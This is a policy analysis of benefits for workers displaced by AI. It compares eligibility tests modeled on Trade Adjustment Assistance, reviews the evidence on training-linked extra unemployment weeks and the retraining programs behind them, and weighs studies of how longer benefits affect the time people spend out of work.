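For six decades, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) required a similar decision about who counted as displaced by foreign trade. Under the Trade Act of 1974, that decision had two stages, covering first the workplace and then the individual worker.

A group of three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state agency began by sending a petition to the U.S. Department of Labor. In the usual case, the department then investigated whether:

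1. the employer had laid off a significant number of workers or was about to
2. its sales or production had fallen
3. imports of competing products had risen
4. those imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs and to the fall in sales or production.

Imports had to be an important cause, but not necessarily the most important one. A petition could also succeed if the employer had moved production abroad. Investigators collected figures from the employer and could ask its customers whether they had switched to imported products.

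If the department certified the workplace, people laid off there could apply to their state for benefits without each having to prove that trade was to blame. The certification normally covered layoffs from one year before the petition until two years after the department's decision. Under a similar rule for AI, all four laid-off bookkeepers could qualify.

The main income support under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the Trade Readjustment Allowance, which generally matched the worker's regular weekly benefit and began after regular benefits ran out. Most recipients had to be in approved training or have a waiver. Under the rules Congress passed in 2015, someone in full-time training could receive payments for up to 130 weeks, counting regular benefits, compared with the 52 weeks reported for the Wyden draft. TAA also helped with training costs, job searches, moving expenses and health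 insurance.

The investigation took too long for workers with short benefits. The department was supposed to decide within 40 days, counted from the day somebody filed a petition. Suppose a group of workers in Florida filed four weeks after losing their jobs and got an answer on the last permitted day. Nearly ten of their 12 weeks of regular benefits would be gone before they knew whether they could afford a long course. Workers who had never heard of the program and had no union to file for them might not have petitioned at all.

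The department also denied many petitions, including those of the workers who made up the comparison group in Hyman and colleagues' study. A group could ask the department to reconsider and then take the case to the U.S. Court of International Trade, but a worker who needed to enroll in a course that month could not wait for a ruling.

For most of its history, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered only workers whose firms produced goods. Congress added service firms in 2009, then let that coverage lapse and restored it more than once. A call center worker whose job moved overseas could therefore qualify in some years but not others. AI mostly threatens office and service jobs, so a new program that copied TAA's older rules would exclude many of the workers it was meant to help.

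TAA expired at the end of June 2022, so only workers covered by petitions approved before then can receive benefits. Dunn notes that before the program expired, Senator Gary Peters had proposed extending it to job losses from automation.

Certification would probably be harder for AI than for trade. Customs records show what the country imports, and a customer can usually name a foreign supplier. A company's subscription to a general-purpose AI model is much weaker evidence, because the company may use the same model to draft letters, check invoices and answer customers. Investigators could ask which tasks the laid-off workers did and whether AI, remaining staff or new hires do them now. That would produce better evidence than a checkbox, but it would take far more staff. To help the small accounting firm that lost its clients, investigators would also have to question those clients and perhaps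 look into the rival's software.

Dunn suggests automatically giving benefits like TAA's to everyone covered by a mass layoff notice, so nobody would have to petition or wait. But workers at small firms would not qualify, while people who lost their jobs because of a factory fire or a merger would qualify along with those replaced by AI.

### Occupation lists, workers' declarations and having no test

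An agency could instead publish a list of occupations that AI is shrinking and accept anyone who loses a job in one of them. The accounting firm's bookkeepers would then qualify without an investigation of their employer or its rival. A bookkeeper who lost a job at a restaurant that closed because of a rent increase would also qualify. A warehouse worker replaced by an AI-controlled robot would not qualify until the agency added warehouse work to the list.

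The list should depend on actual falls in employment and hiring, because predictions can be badly wrong, as they were for radiologists. States would also need to know each claimant's occupation, but employers' quarterly wage records generally show a worker's earnings and not the job title. If bookkeepers were on the list, an office manager who had done a little bookkeeping would have a reason to call herself one.

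Letting workers declare that they lost their jobs to AI would be even faster, but many would not know whether they had. A bookkeeper may know that her company bought new software but not that it also lost its largest customer. A cautious worker might not make the declaration and miss out on 26 weeks of benefits that a bolder coworker received. Self-declaration would also invite fraud, as it did in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

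The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, would drop the test of individual cause. It would pay for training, help for workers changing jobs, and grants to employers, using money linked to AI infrastructure. No worker would have to show that AI was "the sole or primary cause" of the job loss. The Labor Department would give priority to certain groups, including:

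- people receiving unemployment benefits
- people whose hours or earnings have fallen substantially
- recent graduates and entry-level workers who face a decline in hiring
- workers in occupations, industries or regions exposed to technological change

The department would find them using data such as benefit claims, wage records and hiring trends. The bill would also offer states grants to add job titles, hours and job locations to their wage records, which would make a list of occupations easier to enforce.

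This approach reaches the graduate who was never hired and the bookkeeper whose firm lost business to a rival that uses AI. It works for a fund with a limited budget because officials can help the highest-priority groups first and stop when the money runs out. Transition Wages would be harder to run that way if the law promised them to everyone who qualified. If applicants didn't have to show that AI caused their job loss, anyone who lost a job and enrolled in approved training could claim the extra weeks, and the cost would depend on how many people chose to retrain.

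Each test makes different mistakes if the aim is to pay only workers displaced by AI.

| Test | Who could wrongly miss out | Who could wrongly get in |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's statement | Workers whose employer does not admit to using AI or has no duty to report | Workers whose employer blames AI for an ordinary layoff |
| Certified workplace | Workers for whom nobody files a petition, or whose petition fails for lack of evidence | Workers at the same site who lost their jobs for another reason |
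| List of occupations | Workers in occupations the agency has not yet listed | Workers in listed occupations whose employer closed for another reason |
| Worker's declaration | Workers who don't know that AI was involved | Workers who guess wrong or lie |
| No test of cause | Nobody, on the ground of cause | Everyone whom AI did not displace |

### Which mistakes matter more

As long as AI causes only a small share of job losses, even a fairly accurate test would mostly accept people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 people who lose their jobs lose them to AI, and all 1,000 apply. A test that recognizes 80 percent of the real cases accepts 16 of the 20. If it also wrongly accepts 5 percent of the other 980, that adds 49 people, so about three quarters of the 65 accepted would not have lost their jobs to AI.

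If AI instead caused 200 of the 1,000 job losses, the same test would correctly accept 160 people and wrongly accept 40. AI job losses are few now, so they are harder to identify than they would be if they became more common.

If Transition Wages used a broader definition and covered displacement by "technological change", as Blake's article describes, a state would not have to decide whether an accounting program counts as AI or as ordinary software. It would still have to decide whether a worker lost their job because of technology or because of weak sales, bad management or foreign competition.

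How much the remaining mistakes matter depends on the purpose of the benefit. A bookkeeper might lose her job because a rent increase closed the restaurant she worked for. Paying her would be a mistake if the benefit is meant to compensate workers for harm done by AI, but not if it is meant to give them time to change occupation, because she faces the same shortage of bookkeeping jobs as a bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with software.

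For a benefit tied to retraining, the more useful question is whether workers can expect to find another job in their old occupation. A regularly updated list of shrinking occupations comes closest to measuring this, and a state could apply one much faster than the TAA program certified workplaces. Workers whose occupations are not on the list could still petition. A state could accept an employer's admission that AI replaced a worker as sufficient proof, but New York's experience suggests it would be unwise to treat an employer's silence as proof that AI was not involved.

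## Does tying benefits to training lead to better jobs

Transition Wages would go only to workers who retrain, so the program's value depends largely on whether training leads them to better jobs than they would have found anyway. Several states already pay extra weeks of benefits on this condition, and economists have followed hundreds of thousands of people through federal training programs. Their findings range from lower earnings four years after the layoff to gains that were still large after nine years.

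### States that already pay extra weeks for training

Congress tried to spread the idea in 2009, when the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act offered states $7 billion to reform their unemployment benefits. A state got a third of its share for counting claimants' most recent earnings, much as Section 105 of the Wyden draft would require. It got the rest for having two of four other reforms in place, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *States’ Decisions to Adopt Unemployment Compensation Provisions* (2016). One of the four was paying extra weeks to people in approved training who had used up their benefits.

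The law set the benefits at 26 weeks and required workers to make satisfactory progress in their course, as Massachusetts noted in its application for the money. Workers from declining occupations could qualify regardless of what had caused the decline.

According to NELP (2015), 15 states passed laws to pay benefits for the training weeks, and 39 states shared $4.4 billion for all the reforms. The research firm Mathematica found that a state's decision often depended on whether the federal money would exceed the expected cost of the new benefits. The new laws could not include an end date, but NELP pointed out that states could repeal them after receiving the money.

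Massachusetts, Washington State and California all have programs of this kind. The table draws on the Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance's *430 CMR 9.00*, California EDD's *Training Extension* and, for Washington, *Effect of community and technical college course work on annual earnings* by Aviles, Bordelon and colleagues (2015). California's 52-week limit comes from the California Unemployment Insurance Code's *California Training Benefits Program* (2011).

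| | Massachusetts | Washington State | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weeks | Up to 26 | Up to 26 | Enough to bring the total to 52 |
| When to apply | By the 20th paid week | Before the claim year ends, for displaced workers | By the 16th week of benefits |
| Main group eligible | Workers who have lost a job for good and are unlikely to find suitable work with their current skills | Workers from occupations in local decline | Claimants whose training the state has approved |

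A displaced bookkeeper in one of these states may therefore already be able to get much of what Transition Wages would offer. Massachusetts also has a more workable test than requiring proof that AI caused the layoff. Claimants must be unable to find suitable work with their current skills, and one way to prove this is to show that technological change has made those skills obsolete.

A worker who needs retraining can still fail to qualify for support. In *Board of Review Decision 352-NJ7F-2RPD*, from April 2026, the Massachusetts Board of Review heard the appeal of a 59-year-old who had lost his job as a director of information technology. He testified that AI had left him no chance of working in the field, and the only job he had found in seven months was part-time, serving food at football games. He wanted to take a 26-week online course in medical billing. The state refused to support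 him because it thought his education and experience made retraining unnecessary. The board decided that he did need retraining, but turned him down because he had not yet enrolled. To win his appeal, he would have had to start the course while the state was still refusing to support him.

Few people use such programs. Washington's had 21,033 participants from 2002 through 2012, and claims for extra weeks of this kind are rare nationwide.

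Washington's program has had both a favorable and an unfavorable evaluation. Aviles and colleagues, writing for the state agency that runs it, compared people who entered between 2006 and 2009 with similar claimants who did not take part. They estimated that participants later earned $2,872 to $16,710 more, but called the findings exploratory. They also studied only participants with earnings, so people who finished a course and never found work did not lower the average.

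The Washington legislature's audit committee, however, concluded that the program was not raising participants' earning power as intended and recommended that lawmakers consider ending or changing it. The Washington State Employment Security Department (2025) responded by consulting interested groups about possible changes. Washington offers the same 26 weeks that Transition Wages reportedly would, for much the same purpose, so Wyden's design could have the same problem.

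### What retraining did for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which also paid for the courses, was a larger test of the same idea. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar but ineligible manufacturing workers from the same areas. The study followed both groups, who had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, for four years.

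| | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Took any training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education and training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a credential | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

The participants studied much more and gained many more qualifications than the comparison group, but they earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. When they worked, their wages were lower and their jobs were less likely to offer benefits such as health insurance.

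Bad timing may explain part of this. Most of the comparison group went back to work before the recession that began in late 2007, while many trainees finished their courses during it. The two groups may also have differed in ways the data did not show. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their regular benefits, TAA seemed to raise employment by the end of the study and leave earnings unchanged. They consider this the most favorable reading of the evidence.

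Only 37 percent of people who trained for a particular occupation were working in it. The share was over half for those who trained as health care practitioners, production workers or drivers, but about a third for those who trained for office and administrative work.

Younger participants lost the most income while they studied, but had roughly caught up with the comparison group by the middle of the third year. Older participants were still behind after four years. That supports Third Way's proposal to offer older workers wage insurance instead.

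*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) found a more favorable result, using a better comparison and a longer follow-up. The Labor Department assigned each TAA petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved petitions more readily than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help because different people handled their cases. Comparing such groups is close to running a randomized experiment.

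Hyman used Census Bureau records on about 300,000 workers to estimate that those who took up TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. But ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain. In areas with high unemployment, TAA also made workers 28 percentage points more likely to change industry, while wage insurance had no such effect.

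By the tenth year, however, people who had received TAA were earning no more per year than people who had not. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects the skills those courses taught had gone out of date.

TAA training cost about $10,000 a year per worker for two years, and the extra unemployment benefits cost another $15,000 a year. The total of $50,000 is about as much as the worker gained. Hyman puts the program's annual rate of return between zero and 9.1 percent and considers this a low estimate, partly because not all eligible workers used the program.

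Hyman's study is the stronger evidence that long retraining can work for displaced workers. But it covered workers from firms hurt by imports or offshoring, and Hyman leaves open whether the results apply to automation.

### A randomized trial of federal training

The Labor Department ran a randomized trial of its main training programs for job seekers. Under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998, public job centers offered basic help to everyone, more intensive help from staff to some, and money for training to fewer still. In 28 randomly chosen areas, researchers used a lottery to decide whether each person could get all three, only the first two, or only basic help. The Employment and Training Administration's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports more than 34,000 participants.

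The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) reports that the trial was inconclusive on training. Within 30 months, half of the people who could get WIA money for training had enrolled in a course. But so had 41 percent of those who could get only the first two kinds of help, using their own money or other funding. The program therefore raised enrollment by only 9 percentage points.

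With a difference that small, a real benefit could go undetected. If training raised earnings by $2,000 a year for each additional person who enrolled, average earnings in the whole group would rise by only $180, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Still, access to WIA-funded training did not raise earnings within 30 months, even though the typical course took about five months and ended in the eighth month of the study. The U.S. Department of Labor thought later gains were unlikely. Of the people with full access who trained for a specific occupation, 41 percent found a job in it, about the same share as in TAA.

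The intensive help did better, raising earnings by about $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys, or $3,300 over three years according to administrative records. Yet the people who could get it received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help than those limited to basic services, along with more workshops and skills assessments. This supports Michele Evermore's view that many unemployed people need good advice more than a long course. The bookkeeper might benefit from seeing an adviser before she enrolls in a course.

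The trial took place when unemployment was high and training money was short, and 77 percent of participants had no more than a high school diploma. A laid-off software developer might benefit more from a course or have less need for one.

### Which courses raise pay

The field of study makes a large difference. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) covers about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with the same employer. About 16,000 of them later earned community college credits. The paper compares how earnings changed as people earned more credits, allowing for each worker's earlier earnings trend.

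| Courses equal to one academic year | Men's earnings | Women's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All courses, on average | 9% higher | 13% higher |
| Technical courses, including math, science, health professions and skilled trades | 14% higher | 29% higher |
| Other courses, including business, sales and humanities | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |

Suppose the bookkeeper turns down the $800-a-week job to take a 39-week course, giving up $31,200 in wages. If she later earns 13 percent more than that job would have paid, or $104 a week, she will need almost six years to make up the loss. With a technical course that raises her pay by 29 percent, she will need about two years and seven months. A business course, perhaps the most natural choice for a bookkeeper, might never pay for itself. These figures leave out tuition and any benefits she draws while she studies.

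The same arithmetic helps explain why evaluations disagree. If researchers stopped counting four years after she enrolled, the technical course would look like a success and the average course like a failure, even though both had raised her pay. A ten-year study would count more of the gain and show whether it faded.

Links with employers seem to matter as well. Sector-based training prepares people for jobs in one industry, often in close collaboration with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers and found lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. In WorkAdvance, the program it examined most closely, the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations.

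One training program, Project QUEST, was still raising earnings after nine years. People randomly given a place earned $33,496 in the ninth year, 20 percent more than the $28,006 earned by those who were not. According to Straight Talk on Evidence's *Not all program effects fade* (2019), no other American training program had by then shown such large long-term gains in a well-run randomized trial.

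Other results have been less consistent. WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people with four training providers. The research organization MDRC reported that in the first three years, only some providers raised earnings, and only in some years.

Successful sector programs also do much more than pay for a course. According to J-PAL (2022), a research network that specializes in randomized trials, they screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, teach toward a certificate that the industry recognizes, and give students practical support. The screening doesn't bias the trials, because the lottery takes place among people who have already passed it. But it means the results apply to people the programs would accept. Policymakers could not expect the same gains from Transition Wages if any displaced worker could draw them for any approved course.

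### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

Most of this evidence comes from factory workers or people on low wages, many of whom trained long before current AI systems existed. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) looked at people leaving occupations with many tasks AI could do. One of the economists gave customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks as common examples in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025). Movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers were among the least exposed.

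The study used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the 2014 law that replaced WIA, and matched people who took training with similar people who got only job search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. The economists attribute most of the gain to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

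At $3,000 a quarter, the bookkeeper would earn an extra $12,000 a year. However, in the August 2025 version of their study, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues included only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters before the program and the three after it. The study can therefore show whether training raised pay for people who found work, but not whether it helped them find work. The nine months after the program are also too short to tell whether the gains fade, as they did under TAA.

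The gains were also largest when employers were struggling to hire. If firms consider less experienced applicants only when workers are scarce, training will help less when many people are looking for jobs at once. With few employers hiring in late 2026, a new graduate might have a harder time finding work than one who finished in 2022.

Earnings gains also depended on the target occupation. In the August 2025 version, people who left exposed occupations and trained for other jobs with high exposure to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than similar workers gained from more general training. But the economists estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could earn more by moving to more AI-intensive jobs.

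Exposure scores are an imperfect guide to which jobs are safe. They measure which tasks AI could do, and a worker in an exposed job may become more productive rather than lose the job. A job with a low score isn't necessarily safe either, since self-driving vehicles could replace drivers, whose work today's language models cannot do.

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) found that WIOA rarely moved people out of easily automated work. They analyzed about 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were complete enough to tell, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Most of the improvement they found came from higher wages rather than moves to less routine work, and some low earners' wages would probably have recovered anyway.

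The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, while Hyman, Lahey and colleagues measured the effect on people who did. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine a job was, which is a better guide to its exposure to earlier kinds of automation than to AI. A cashier who became a marketing copywriter would count as a success on their measure, even though she might be more exposed to AI than before.

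Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data, though the people who get them may differ from other participants. Apprenticeships made up 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24, so the shortage of places may be a bigger obstacle for the bookkeeper than the shortage of benefits.

Many workers exposed to AI may manage without a long training course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI and rates 23.9 million of them as better placed than the typical American worker to cope with a job change. About 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. A program that paid everyone who enrolled would spend much of its money on the better-placed workers unless it gave priority to those with fewer options.

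### How much of a course 26 weeks would cover

Suppose the bookkeeper has 26 weeks of regular benefits and enrolls in a course after using ten of them to look for work. The table shows how many weeks of each course she would have to complete without benefits.

| Course | Approximate length | Unpaid weeks now | Unpaid weeks with 26 weeks of Transition Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical course in the WIA trial | 22 weeks | 6 | 0 |
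| The medical billing certificate in the Massachusetts case | 26 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| One academic year at a community college | 39 weeks | 23 | 0 |
| Average for TAA participants who trained | 74 weeks | 58 | 32 |
| Associate degree | 104 weeks | 88 | 62 |

The 74 weeks comes from dividing the average of 49 weeks for all TAA participants by the 66 percent who took training.

Transition Wages would make the most difference for courses lasting four to ten months. That would suit many displaced workers. Displaced workers who earned credits in Jacobson and colleagues' study completed about two thirds of an academic year on average, or roughly 26 weeks of full-time study. But Hyman found that gains faded where training was short, which suggests that some courses Transition Wages could cover in full might not help for long.

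Benefits would last through even a one-academic-year course only if it starts promptly. If the bookkeeper decides in October to retrain and the course begins in January, she could use another 12 weeks of benefits while waiting, leaving 30 weeks for a 39-week course. A short wait to enter a popular nursing or technical program could leave her without support in the final months, when she has the most to lose by dropping out.

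Congress could pay for more weeks, as it did under Trade Adjustment Assistance, or let students save their Transition Wages until the course begins. It could also limit the extra weeks to courses in fields where longer study has clearly led to better jobs, such as health professions and skilled trades.

### What the training condition should require

The simplest condition would be enrollment, which an agency can check with one message to the school. But a worker could then sign up, stop attending and keep the money. A stricter rule would also require attendance and progress. Massachusetts requires both, and it stops payment for any week when a student misses three or more days, except for illness or disability. Economists Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan similarly suggested linking students' financial aid to their performance, in a proposal for The Hamilton Project, an economic policy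 group at Brookings.

Requiring completion would be harder to justify. Workers need the money while they study, so the state would have to pay first and demand repayment from those who did not finish. If the bookkeeper left a 26-week course in week 20 for a good job, she would owe the state money for taking the kind of job the program is meant to lead to. The threat of a large debt would also discourage people who weren't sure they could pass. In the WIA trial, nearly four in five of the people with full access who enrolled in training completed a program within 30 months without such a threat.

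Rules about hours involve a similar trade-off. Massachusetts generally requires at least 20 hours a week of supervised classes, or 12 credits a semester at a college. This makes it harder for a sham school to collect money for students who do nothing, but it also excludes self-paced online courses, which may be the only kind a parent or a rural worker can manage. *Board of Review Decision 352-NDKF-6PNH* (June 2026) refused another Massachusetts claimant extra weeks on this ground. Washington, by contrast, dropped its full-time requirement for displaced workers in 2011.

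An early deadline encourages workers to enroll while they have enough weeks of benefits left to finish training, but it may force them to choose a course before they know whether they can find work in their old occupation. Washington State once gave claimants 90 days from their eligibility notice to submit a training plan and 120 days to enroll. It later gave displaced workers until the end of their claim year. Since advice from staff seems to help, Congress could require claimants to meet an adviser early and let them choose a course later.

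The hardest part is deciding which courses to approve. Jacobs and Canedy note that people with federal training vouchers face more than 75,000 programs without comparable information about results. States narrow the choice in different ways:

- In Washington, the state lists the occupations in demand in each area, and local workforce councils adjust the list.
- In California, one route to approval requires both the school and the program to be on a state list, as California EDD explains.
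- In Massachusetts, a course must prepare students for an occupation in demand and normally place 70 percent of them in related jobs.

Massachusetts's 70 percent standard is demanding. In the TAA and WIA studies, only about 40 percent of the people who trained for an occupation ended up working in it, although those figures may include students who dropped out. But Massachusetts also treats any program approved under WIOA as approved for its own extra weeks of benefits, so those programs may not have to meet the standard.

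Placement rates also reflect past hiring. Massachusetts uses the most recent 12 months of data and counts an occupation as in demand if jobs are available now, even if employers may soon need fewer people. The former IT director's course in medical billing, which is office work, could have had a good placement record and still prepared him for another job that AI would take over. An agency could reduce that risk by checking current job openings before each new class and favoring courses where employers have agreed to interview or hire the graduates.

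## Would longer benefits keep people out of work

A worker who takes a 26-week course spends half a year out of the job market. Opponents of new benefits fear more broadly that paying people while they are unemployed will keep them out of work longer. Economists have often tested this by comparing people who could draw larger or longer benefits with similar people who could not. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2024) gathered 91 estimates from 57 studies, and 95 percent of the estimates showed that more generous benefits lengthened unemployment. The dispute is over how much they lengthen it and whether the extra time is wasted.

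### Why people search for longer

More weeks of benefits lower the reward for taking a job soon. Suppose the bookkeeper draws $600 a week and could start the $800-a-week job tomorrow. If her benefits run out on Friday, turning the job down will soon leave her with no income. If she has 27 weeks left, each week of waiting costs her only $200. She stays out of work longer because other people bear most of the cost, which economists call moral hazard.

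Benefits also give people without savings time to look properly. If the bookkeeper has $500 in the bank and rent due, she has to take the $800 job, even if she would probably find one at $1,000 with three more weeks of searching. A colleague with $20,000 in the bank would keep looking. Benefits let the bookkeeper do the same. Economists call this a liquidity effect.

Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, separated the effect of having more cash (liquidity) from the effect of being paid only while unemployed (moral hazard). Workers keep a lump sum of severance pay even if they start a new job the next day, so it doesn't reward them for staying unemployed, yet it also lengthened unemployment. Higher benefits lengthened unemployment much more in households that were short of cash. Chetty concluded that liquidity accounted for 60 percent of the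 extra unemployment that benefits cause.

The colleague with savings pays for her own search and continues only because she expects it to be worth the money. If benefits lead the bookkeeper to make the same choice, they have made up for her lack of savings rather than distorted her judgment, so those extra weeks are not a waste in the way that moral hazard is.

The 60 percent figure may not apply to everyone. *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and the Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Campos, García-Pérez and Reggio, 2022) found that moral hazard was the larger effect in Spain between 1992 and 2012. Moral hazard would probably also be the larger effect among laid-off software developers with savings, who can afford to search without benefits.

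The extra weeks also protect households when they have little left to spend. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, found that spending stays low after benefits run out. They calculated that longer benefits do four times as much as higher ones to keep a household's spending steady. If money is limited, that favors extra weeks over the higher weekly amounts in Title I and Senator Kelly's bill.

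Economists differ widely on the best weekly benefit when they weigh how much it steadies unemployed workers' spending against how much it prolongs unemployment. Chetty put it at more than 50 percent of the former wage, while Cohen and Ganong put it at 28 percent. Title I would require 75 percent, up to the state's maximum.

### What happened in Germany and Missouri

Comparing states with long and short benefits would be misleading, because American benefits last longest where unemployment is high. Economists therefore compare people who were eligible for different lengths of benefits for reasons unrelated to the job market.

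In Germany, how long people could draw unemployment benefits depended on their exact age, so those just past a birthday could draw them for longer than those just short of it. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) compared such groups over twenty years of booms and recessions. It weighed the extra time out of work that longer benefits caused against the support they gave people whose benefits would otherwise have run out, and found that this balance was significantly better in recessions than in booms.

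In April 2011, Missouri cut regular unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 to get four state senators to stop blocking federal money for extended benefits. The cut also automatically took ten weeks off a temporary federal program, so people who claimed after April 13 could draw 57 weeks of benefits instead of 73. The bill became law within five days, so workers had almost no chance to claim early.

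Johnston and Mas (2020), in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, compared people who claimed just before and just after the cut.

| Outcome | Effect of losing 16 weeks |
|---|---|
| Time on benefits | 7.2 weeks shorter |
| Time out of work | About 4 weeks shorter |
| Chance of still drawing benefits in week 20 | 7.5 percentage points lower |
| Chance of having a job in the third quarter of 2011 | 8.5 percentage points higher |
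| Pay in the new job | No significant difference |

Some workers looked ahead and left benefits within the first 20 weeks, although they could have stayed for 57. But people who used up all 57 weeks did not then find jobs any faster than people who still had benefits. Because of the cut, people lost 7.2 weeks of benefits but gained only about four weeks of work, so they had neither a job nor benefits for about three weeks.

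When many people in Missouri searched harder for work at once, they do not seem to have just taken jobs from one another. The state's unemployment rate fell by almost a percentage point compared with similar states, about as much as Johnston and Mas had predicted by assuming that the new job seekers took no jobs from other people.

### Why studies of the Great Recession found smaller effects

Congress extended benefits repeatedly during and after the recession of 2007–2009, until people in some states could draw them for 99 weeks. Economists tried several ways to separate the effect of these extensions from the effect of the recession.

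Jesse Rothstein estimated that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and Henry Farber and Robert Valletta estimated 0.4 points for 2010. The average extension at the time was 63 weeks, so each added week had very little effect. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis studied cases where states paid longer benefits only because early unemployment figures were wrong. This happens because the triggers for longer benefits use the first published figures, which the government later revises. Two other teams, one led by Marcus Hagedorn and the other by Christopher Boone, compared counties on either side of state borders.

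An early version of *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) converts the results to a common scale.

| Study | Change in unemployment rate from 13 more weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | 0.02 points lower |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 0.01 points higher |
| Rothstein | 0.02 to 0.10 points higher |
| Farber and Valletta | 0.08 points higher |
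| Johnston and Mas | 0.57 to 0.81 points higher |
| Hagedorn and colleagues | 0.72 points higher |

The figures may be low mainly because benefits already lasted so long. Acosta and colleagues compared states that had adopted optional triggers for longer benefits with states that met the same conditions but had not adopted them, using data from 1980 to 2019. Adding 13 weeks raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points when benefits lasted less than 60 weeks, but had almost no effect when they already lasted 60 weeks or more. Few people are out of work for that long. Even in 2012, half of the unemployed had been looking for work for 19 weeks or less.

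Transition Wages would probably begin after 26 weeks of regular benefits, or 12 in Florida under current law. The Great Recession extensions came much later in a worker's unemployment, so the reassuring findings about them are of little use for predicting the effects of Transition Wages.

Missouri does not fit this pattern, since its benefits were long and the effect of cutting them was large. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the cut acted like a cut to shorter benefits. It removed weeks from the middle of a claim, so workers had to move from the state program to the federal one earlier, and more of them than expected may have failed to make the switch.

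The Hagedorn and Boone teams disagree mostly because they used different methods and data. According to Equitable Growth's *Do extended U.S. unemployment insurance benefits reduce employment?*, the studies that found large effects used local unemployment figures that come partly from a statistical model, while Boone and colleagues used employment counts from unemployment insurance records. Border comparisons also have a weakness, because people can live in one county and work in the next. The errors that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used lasted only about four months, which may have been too short for workers to change their plans.

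Longer benefits can also create jobs, because the unemployed spend the money. Coglianese found that extensions may have raised employment growth, and ruled out a substantial negative effect. But extra weeks add little money to a local economy. In the states Acosta and colleagues studied, a typical extension paid out about $7 a month per person when benefits were still fairly short.

### What the pandemic added

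The best-known pandemic studies tested larger payments rather than more weeks of benefits. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024) found in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that the largest benefit increase in American history raised spending a great deal but had a small effect on how quickly people found jobs.

The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* describes a 2021 study by Kyle Coombs and colleagues, which found that people became more likely to return to work when they lost their unemployment benefits altogether, but not when they lost only the $300 weekly supplement.

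That suggests the number of weeks may matter more than the amount. When Acosta and colleagues added 2020–2022 to their data, the effect of 13 more weeks rose from 0.28 to 0.44 percentage points, though the estimate became less precise. But the pandemic is a poor guide to AI displacement because many people were waiting for their old employer to call them back, which a bookkeeper replaced by software cannot expect.

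### How much time 26 more weeks might add

Economists usually report these effects as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.46 means that when benefits can last 10 percent longer, people stay unemployed 4.6 percent longer. That was the average in the studies of benefit duration that Cohen and Ganong collected, but they think it is too high because journals and researchers prefer statistically significant findings, which were at least eight times more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they predict an elasticity of 0.23 for the United States.

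The average American recipient spends just under 16 weeks on benefits, and most states allow up to 26. One more week raises that maximum by 3.8 percent. At an elasticity of 0.23, that lengthens the average time on benefits by 0.9 percent, or 0.14 weeks. Twenty-six more weeks would lengthen it by about 3.7 weeks.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The Missouri figure needs no conversion, because Johnston and Mas measured the effect in weeks.

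| Estimate | Extra time per added week | Extra time for 26 added weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Cohen and Ganong's range for effects on a whole labor market (0.08) | 0.05 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Cohen and Ganong's prediction (0.23) | 0.14 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Missouri, time out of work | 0.25 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
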